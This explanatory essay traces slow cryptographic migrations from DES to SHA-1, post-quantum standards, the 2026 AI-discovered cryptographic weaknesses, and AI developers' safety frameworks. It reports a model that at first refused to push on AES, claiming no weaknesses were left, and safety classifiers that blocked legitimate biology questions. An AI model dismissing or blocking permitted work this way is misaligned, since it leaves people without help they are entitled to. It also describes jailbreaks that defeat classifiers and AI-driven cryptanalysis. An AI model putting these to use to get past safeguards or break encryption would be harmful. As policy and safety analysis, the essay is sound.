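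These numbers partly support both sides of the 1976 dispute. Diffie and Hellman's estimate of $5,000 a key implies spreading the cost of their machine over about four and a half years of continuous running. By the same method, the EFF machine cost nearly $700 a key, and Wiener's design would have cost about $75. Diffie and Hellman's forecast of $50 by 1987 was therefore several years early, at least for publicly known machines, and 1990 was a reasonable guess for the first practical machine. But NBS had expected DES to last fifteen years, and it was still a federal standard after twenty-three years.

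NBS had a remedy from the start. It knew, as Tuchman did, that running DES three times with different keys would raise the effective key length to 112 or 168 bits, though it did not stress this in its public reply. It also had the authority to change the standard, which it reviewed every five years. But it had set no condition for requiring the longer version, such as a price per recovered key, so at each review it could find DES adequate for the moment.

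NIST began looking for a successor to DES in 1997, after two decades of estimates but before the EFF built its machine. It published the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of 128 bits or more, on 26 November 2001 (NIST, 2001), and withdrew DES in 2005. Diffie had expected DES to stay in use because of the "vast investment in DES equipment" around the world.

### Hashes and birthdays

MD5 and SHA-1, unlike DES, are hash functions. They turn a file of any size into a short digest that serves as its fingerprint. Digital signature software signs the digest instead of the whole document because the digest is quicker to handle. This is safe only while nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same digest. With a collision, a fraudster could get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a ruinous one.

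Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, and they are easier to find than one might expect. In a room of 23 people the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. Hashes work the same way. An *n*-bit digest has 2ⁿ possible values, and someone who hashes *q* files has about *q*²/2 pairs to compare. A match becomes likely when the number of pairs approaches 2ⁿ, which takes roughly

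2^(*n*/2) trials.

The birthday bound, the number of trials a brute-force search needs to find a collision, is 2⁶⁴ for MD5, with its 128-bit digests, and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, with its 160-bit digests. No hash of the same length can resist collisions better. Cryptographers call a hash broken when somebody finds a method that needs fewer trials, even if the number is still too large for any computer. The break is theoretical at first and becomes practical when somebody produces a collision or uses one to do harm.

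### MD5, from a warning to a false update

In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the central component of MD5. He had to start the calculation from a value that real software never uses, so this was not a collision in MD5 itself, but he still recommended moving to other hashes. RSA Laboratories, part of the company that MD5's inventor had co-founded, advised against MD5 for new applications that needed protection from collisions, but considered existing signatures safe. Both recommendations were sound, but neither included a date for removing MD5 from existing systems.

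In August 2004, the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented real MD5 collisions. A large computer could find one in about an hour, whereas a generic birthday search would need about 2⁶⁴ trials. Some users could still dismiss the attack because the colliding files were gibberish. In 2007, Marc Stevens and two colleagues largely answered that objection with a method for making two files collide even when they began with different, meaningful text.

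Certificates were an obvious target because browsers use them to check that a website, such as a bank's, is real. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates. On 30 December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had used an MD5 collision to make themselves a certificate authority that every major browser trusted. A criminal with the same certificate could have impersonated any secure site. According to their web page, the team had planned to call their talk about the attack "Making the theoretical possible". They dated their certificate so that it had already expired, and withheld the details of the method until March 2009 to give certificate authorities time to respond.

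Finney (2008) reported in *MD5 considered harmful today*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that six certificate authorities were still using MD5. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the research team collected were signed with MD5, and one company, RapidSSL, had issued 97 per cent of those. The team ran the computation for its attack on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing its new certificates with MD5 the same day, but MD5 remained in use elsewhere. In 2012, sixteen years after Dobbertin's warning and eight years after Wang's collisions, security researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and other parts of the Middle East. Its makers had found a Microsoft licensing service that still issued certificates signed with MD5, and they used a collision to forge one that made Flame look like a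 Windows update. Stevens examined the forged certificate and found that it relied on an unpublished version of the attack, so Flame's makers had done their own cryptanalysis.

### Why replacement was slow

People who put off replacing a hash or a cipher usually cite compatibility. A website can't move to a new hash until its visitors' browsers support it, and a bank can't change ciphers until the machines it connects to support the new one. This was a serious obstacle to replacing SHA-1. In December 2015 Facebook estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of browsers in use could not use its successor, and most of those were on old phones and computers in poorer countries. A few months later the payment company Worldpay needed special permission for new SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its card terminals accepted nothing else.

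VeriSign was still using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates because doing so did it no harm. Compatibility was not the obstacle, since browsers had supported SHA-1 for years. VeriSign said it had already been phasing MD5 out, and it could make the final change within hours once it had a reason to. A browser trusts all its certificate authorities equally, so a forger needs to exploit only the most careless one, and the victims may be customers of a bank that bought its certificate elsewhere. An authority that pays to replace MD5 therefore gets little of the benefit.

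Victims did not complain either, because a forged certificate looks valid to the person it deceives, and someone who reads encrypted messages with a stolen key leaves no trace in them. Even in the case of Flame, researchers found the attack because they were hunting for malware, and its victims would not have known that it relied on a flaw in a hash function.

The belief that a theoretical break was not a real one did the most to make delay seem reasonable. It was often correct at the time. Dobbertin's result did not produce a forgery, and collisions don't affect every use of a hash. But people who relied on this argument seldom said what result would change their minds, and they assumed the attacks would not improve. By the time they saw a practical attack, it was too late for an orderly replacement. According to slides by Sotirov and colleagues, MD5 was broken in 2004, a theoretical attack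 on certificates followed in 2007, and certificate authorities were still signing with MD5 in 2008.

### Browser makers set a date

In February 2005, Wang and two colleagues announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in 2⁶⁹ steps, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ a birthday attack needs. Schneier called this "just on the far edge of feasibility with current technology", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017), but nobody carried it out.

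According to Team Cinnamon's *SHA-1 Collisions*, NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and told federal agencies to stop making new signatures with it after 2013. NIST had limited influence outside government. Browser makers had more, because they could reject a website's certificate and show its visitors an error. In November 2013 Microsoft said that Windows would stop accepting websites' SHA-1 certificates after 2016. The following September, Google said that Chrome would start downgrading the security status of sites whose SHA-1 certificates ran past that date. The certificate authorities and browser makers then agreed, through their joint forum, that the authorities would issue no more SHA-1 certificates from January 2016.

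In the autumn of 2015, some certificate authorities asked for another year to issue SHA-1 certificates. That October, Stevens and two colleagues estimated that a collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing, as SecurityWeek reports, and the authorities withdrew the request. This was only an estimate, like Diffie and Hellman's in 1976, but the authorities already had a deadline, and the estimated cost made an extension hard to justify.

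On 23 February 2017, in *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) released two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Google (2017) counted about nine quintillion (2⁶³) SHA-1 computations in the attack, which would have taken one processor 6,500 years for the first phase and one graphics chip 110 years for the second.

CWI (2017), the Dutch institute where Stevens worked, announced the result with the line "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". That criticism was fair to much of the industry. Programmers' tools such as Git still depended on SHA-1, and in 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove it completely. The criticism was less fair to browser makers. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, and the 2017 method could not have forged one the way the 2008 team had. That required a collision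 between files with different beginnings, which Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin announced in January 2020 after spending about $75,000 on rented computing.

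## Post-quantum encryption: a replacement started early and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

Most users of DES, MD5 and SHA-1 waited for a practical attack before they switched. But NIST began looking for replacements for existing public-key encryption in 2016, when the best-known threat was a quantum computer more powerful than anyone could build. It published the first new standards in August 2024. In December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The quantum computer that NIST was preparing for still did not exist.

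### What Shor's algorithm would break

A cipher such as DES works only if the sender and receiver already share a secret key. A browser connecting to an online shop for the first time shares no key with it, so the two need another way to agree on one. Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a secret for its owner or to check the owner's signature, but only the private key can decrypt the secret or make the signature.

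Each pair of keys depends on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, a system from the late 1970s, the public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Most of the other public-key systems in use in 1994 relied on a related problem, the discrete logarithm.

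That year Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Suppose *N* is 15, and pick a smaller number, such as 7. Dividing the successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The pattern repeats every four steps, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the two prime factors of 15. Some starting numbers don't work, so one may have to try another.

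An ordinary computer can't do this for a large *N*, because the pattern may take more steps to repeat than any computer could count. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It could calculate the remainders for a huge range of powers together, then make the results interfere like waves. Wrong answers would mostly cancel out, and a measurement would give a strong clue to the pattern's length.

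Longer keys, which protect a cipher like DES from brute force, are a poor defence for RSA against quantum computers. An RSA key that is twice as long takes only about eight times as much work to break with Shor's algorithm. Ciphers with a shared key, such as AES, are much safer, and a longer key is enough to protect them.

Shor had proved that his method would work, whereas Szilard's 1934 patent had relied on a nuclear reaction that nobody had seen. Sceptics could therefore doubt only that anyone would build the computer it needed. Qubits lose their contents at the slightest disturbance, so engineers expected to need hundreds or thousands of them to make one reliable qubit. In 2001 a team at IBM used seven qubits to factor 15.

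### Mosca's inequality

A bank could accept Shor's proof and still decide to wait until quantum computers were closer. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a rule for judging whether it can afford to. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration will take, and *z* the number of years until the attack works. The data is exposed if

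*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects a working attack in 15. The last records it encrypts the old way, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker could read them from year 15, three years too soon. Any record encrypted the old way after year 5 would also become readable too soon. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start replacing its encryption three years ago.

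The calculation assumes that someone is copying the encrypted records now to read them later. If nobody were, the hospital would only have to finish before year 15, with seven years to spare. US agencies warned in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that attackers could be targeting sensitive information for this purpose. Replacing most signatures is less urgent, because a forger can't use a future quantum computer to deceive someone in the past.

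The hospital can estimate *x* and *y* from its own records and systems, but *z* is a guess. According to GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), some experts predicted a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years. If an attack came in 10 years, the hospital's data would be exposed for eight years. If it came in 20, the data would be safe with two years to spare. An organisation that waits for experts to narrow that range uses up part of the time it needs to migrate.

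### Choosing replacements in public

In 2015 the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified or other sensitive data, to prepare for quantum computers (Inside Quantum Technology, *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*). NIST called for new algorithms in December 2016 and accepted 69 complete submissions the following year. Cryptographers spent several years trying to break one another's designs.

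Researchers broke quite a few of the candidates for NIST's post-quantum standards. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when researchers found an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. Because NIST had not made SIKE a standard, nobody had to organise a migration away from it.

NIST chose four algorithms in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which create digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, so a breakthrough against lattices would still leave at least one signature standard. In 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses different mathematics.

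Meanwhile, estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need fell sharply. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, and in 2025 Gidney reduced it to under a million running for less than a week. These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, before anyone had built a machine of that size. Someone who tracked only qubit counts in the best laboratories would have missed much of the progress.

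Officials set deadlines before anyone had a working attack. In September 2022 the NSA announced its post-quantum requirements for national security systems (NSA, 2022). *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (Nextgov, 2022) reports that the agency aimed to complete the transition by 2035, in line with a presidential memorandum. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the migration, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal deadline moved from 2035 to 2030. Google had set itself a target of 2029.

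Web traffic moved to post-quantum encryption faster than most organisations did. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and network companies could switch it on through software updates, as they had with earlier security changes. They usually combined a new method with an old one, so that an attacker would have to break both. Website certificates had hardly begun to move to post-quantum methods.

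Progress was much slower inside organisations. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) reported that most had not listed where they used cryptography, let alone begun to replace it. The traffic figure can therefore make organisations seem safer than they are. A bank's customers may reach its website through a modern connection while its payment terminals and internal systems still use the old algorithms.

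Even so, this migration was much better prepared than the one from DES. In the 1970s NBS had published an estimate of what it would cost to break its standard and knew a way to strengthen it, but had no date for requiring the stronger version. This time, tested replacements existed and the government had set a date after which it would stop buying the old products. The NSA was also pushing for the change, whereas in the 1970s it had pushed for a shorter key. Officials still had no trigger for bringing the deadlines forward, such as an estimate that breaking the old encryption would take fewer than a million qubits.

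### The attacks Anthropic reported in July 2026

Anthropic had already used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find programmers' mistakes in cryptographic software. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, reported that the model could also find flaws in the algorithms themselves.

The most important result was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. Cryptographers had reviewed HAWK for two years, but the model found a symmetry in its lattice that nobody had exploited. The attack halved the scheme's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

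Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together. One rejected the key idea too early, then another showed how to make it work. The researcher could check the attack by running it.

The other main result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES. The full cipher has ten rounds when used with a 128-bit key, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its security margin. Claude's first attempts ended with messages that such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left to find. A researcher told it that models tended to assume the problem was impossible and needed "a good amount of prompting". Over the next few days, Claude found a way to avoid guessing a value with 256 possibilities. This made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though an attacker would still need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible to obtain.

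The post also described preliminary attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent:

| Scheme | Version attacked | Earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Smallest size | About 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, with as many messages |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under 2³⁰ messages, in under an hour on a desktop computer |
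| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | Practical recovery of the full key |

None of these attacks threatened a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, its larger keys were still impractical to break, and the attacks on ciphers worked only on versions with fewer rounds. But according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. An organisation that needs eight years to migrate can't wait to see how this ability develops.

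The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why this attack was harder to check than the one on HAWK. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is a small improvement to an attack that nobody can run, so experts have to check the reasoning behind it.

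Green was fairly optimistic about the timing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms, so "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". He allowed for one bad outcome, in which AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break existing public-key encryption. Anthropic's researchers had already asked in July what people should do if a model found a weakness with immediate practical consequences. They thought the answer would need input from universities, government and industry, and did not propose one.

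### The announcements of November and December

On 30 November, Anthropic published new quantum algorithms for lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It said its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Tsai also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who explained that the main limitation is that the computation required still grows exponentially with a lattice's rank, although it grows much more slowly than expected with another measure of the lattice's size. Ryan (2026) concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

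Two days later, in a notice titled *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect Nation*, the US National Security Agency told owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agency described this as a threat alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, and added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later.

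The NSA also published a *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA* with the White House's cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The three agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. That evening, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

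Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, asked organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up their migration, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. British officials also confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, but saw no immediate threat.

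On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's recent research. It advised organisations to move their high-risk and critical systems first. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST also planned to bring forward the dates for retiring the old algorithms.

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said researchers at each had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported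 them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

Both companies now plan to move their critical systems first and finish migrating by the end of June 2027, years sooner than they had intended. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, complained that NIST's statement also did not make clear whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

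The secrecy gives organisations time to migrate before criminals learn the method. It also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are, which they could do when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built its DES machine. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is compatible with the official notices, because a mathematical weakness can be real but too expensive to exploit. The history of MD5 shows why waiting for someone to exploit such a weakness would be unwise.

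The lack of detail also confused people about the remedy. Otto's article of 2 December linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers, so a reader could easily have concluded that the government was rushing people towards standards that AI had just weakened. The companies corrected this three days later. Soghoian worried that panic would make organisations migrate hastily, with less planning and testing than they did for the year-2000 computer problem, and that important systems might fail during the change.

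### A replacement built for a different threat

Cryptographers developed the new standards to resist quantum computers, and the standards were already available when AI found weaknesses in older cryptography. The companies say the new standards don't share those weaknesses. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, NIST would only have been asking for submissions. In a hurry, it might have chosen an algorithm like SIKE, which researchers broke in 2022.

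The replacements were useful against the new threat because they relied on different mathematics. Shor's algorithm had left cryptographers little choice but to make that change. If they had faced only faster ordinary computers, they could have lengthened the existing keys, as governments eventually did with DES, but a flaw in the mathematics might then have affected the longer keys too.

Some of this was luck, because AI might have found a serious weakness in the new standards before it found one in the old. Claude found its attack on HAWK by studying a lattice, and Anthropic's papers of 30 November were about problems close to those that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Organisations that had migrated early would have been vulnerable to such a weakness, except where they used the old and new algorithms together. NIST's policy of choosing algorithms based on several kinds of mathematics is therefore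 as important as its early start.

Migration is also far from complete, and it can't protect data that has already been copied. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to migrate within months, which makes *y* in Mosca's inequality very small for anything they send afterwards. But someone who recorded a message in 2020 still has a copy under the old encryption. If that message must stay secret until 2040, its safety depends on how expensive the attack is and who learns to carry it out.

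### The request to pause

Before the December announcements, the NSA had asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses. Reuters reported on 6 December, in an article carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Its two anonymous sources said Google's work had practically stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

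The sources also described proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said it was right for the government to decide who sees what and when. In their joint statement the day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had a different emphasis, citing the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

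*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. In Goldwasser's view, the recent findings showed the need for defences that organisations can change, not that current encryption was failing, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Clearances would also exclude many of the companies' foreign experts, and some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

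After talking to the NSA, IBM's designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, but few people outside intelligence agencies could have found it in the 1970s. In 2026 Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the HAWK attack, and the researcher involved was not a lattice expert, so a similar secret would probably not last 16 years now.

Withholding a known method is easier to defend than stopping the research. Organisations already know they should migrate, so publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders. There is even some case for not looking for further weaknesses in the old algorithms, since each one is another secret that someone could steal. But that argument does not apply to the new algorithms, which the world is about to depend on. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, it is much better to find it before banks and governments finish installing it. A pause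 on all cryptography research delays finding such a flaw. The NSA is also a poor choice of sole judge, because its work includes breaking codes as well as protecting them.

### Whether the labs had prepared

Anthropic and OpenAI had anticipated that their models might become good at breaking codes. They wrote in December that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time. In this case the tests worked as intended, because the companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the government before the public.

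They had also restricted related abilities. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But restricting who may use a released model does not settle what its developer should do when its own staff discover a weakness in encryption that billions of people use.

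There is little evidence of a plan for that situation. Anthropic had procedures for disclosing its July findings and gave HAWK's designers about a month's notice. But nobody used HAWK, so few people needed warning, and Anthropic's researchers called the case of a system in use an open question. In the December statement, neither company mentioned a rule agreed in advance for how long to withhold such a finding or when to stop the research. They were still adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

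## AI capability thresholds that have already been reached

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have had no agreed rule for what to do if their models broke widely used encryption. But in 2023 both companies set out what they would do about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI also planned for one that could break into well-defended computers. Both have since strengthened their safeguards because a model reached one of these thresholds, or because they could no longer show that it hadn't.

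These plans are frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which an AI developer sets capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a typical threshold for biology. A model reaches the level called High if it can meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could have got from tools available in 2021.

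To find out whether a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI staff run automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They decide in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, they can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI is not allowed to release a High model until it has safeguards against misuse and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy without any safeguards.

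At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, for unprecedented dangers. The safeguards for a High model mostly concern its release, but those for a Critical model apply during development.

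Readiness has four parts: a measure, a trigger, someone with authority, and enough time. A framework provides the first three on paper, but it can't guarantee enough time.

### Commitments without dates

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

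People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can both accept this promise. The sceptics give up little by accepting it, because they don't think the condition will ever be met. In 1939 Fermi and Szilard could not agree on how to act on a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction. They might have found it easier to agree in advance on what to do if an experiment found the extra neutrons.

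The promise is also meant to speed up the developer's work on safeguards, since a company that can't use its next model until they exist has a strong reason to build them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked out the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists this as the first goal.

The scheme depends on being able to test whether the condition has been met, and on a company's willingness to wait while its rivals carry on. By 2026 developers had struggled with both. METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 covered accountability and future updates, but only eight gave conditions for halting development.

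### What the developers have changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. For more than two years, it promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite in February. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

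Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It also now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance it preferred honesty about the constraints to "commitments that won’t be followed in practice".

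OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and its second in April 2025. In the second, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would then have to announce the change, show that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

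Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since May 2024. It has alert thresholds, meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level, and a new set of lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. But Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which will be appropriate. It may also count in a model's favour that another developer's public model is equally capable and less protected. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but says it still depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

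All three companies now allow themselves to take their rivals' conduct into account. This is realistic, because one company's restraint does little good if another sells the same capability. But a careless competitor can then lower the standard for everyone, although OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat.

### Biology: when tests could no longer rule it out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools, and treated it as High, also without definitive evidence that the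 system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Showing that a model is far below a capability threshold is much easier than showing that it has crossed one. A model that fails a written test of laboratory knowledge will not be much use to a novice trying to make a bioweapon, but one that passes may be no use either, because knowing the answers is different from getting an untrained person to carry out the work. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to obtain a biological weapon, and those who had help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The result worried the company, although the trial scored only written plans.

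Better evidence came from the research group Active Site, which put 153 novices in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. It gave some AI models and the rest only the internet, and set them harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the group without AI. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

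This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were less dangerous than the companies had feared. The companies could not have known the result in time, so it doesn't show that they were wrong to act. By the time Active Site published its trial in February 2026, developers had already released more capable models, and the trial can't show that those are safe. Any laboratory study will have this problem as long as developers release new models faster than researchers can finish a study.

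Anthropic loosened its requirements twice in the weeks before it activated ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It was mainly worried about large numbers of novices misusing the model, and it thought they were more likely to do so with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than with a stolen copy. Only a few employees could have carried out such a theft. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that had found insiders too hard to guard against would have had good reason to reach the same conclusion, and the timing doesn't make that explanation less likely.

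ASL-3 relies mainly on classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that it had met a goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic had compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is useful progress and better evidence than a promise, but the system can't show that no jailbreaks remain.

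The classifiers also block legitimate work. In September 2026, after customers complained about refusals, Anthropic released versions of its models that interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, Axios reported. Fewer false alarms are an improvement if the classifiers still catch the same dangerous requests, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

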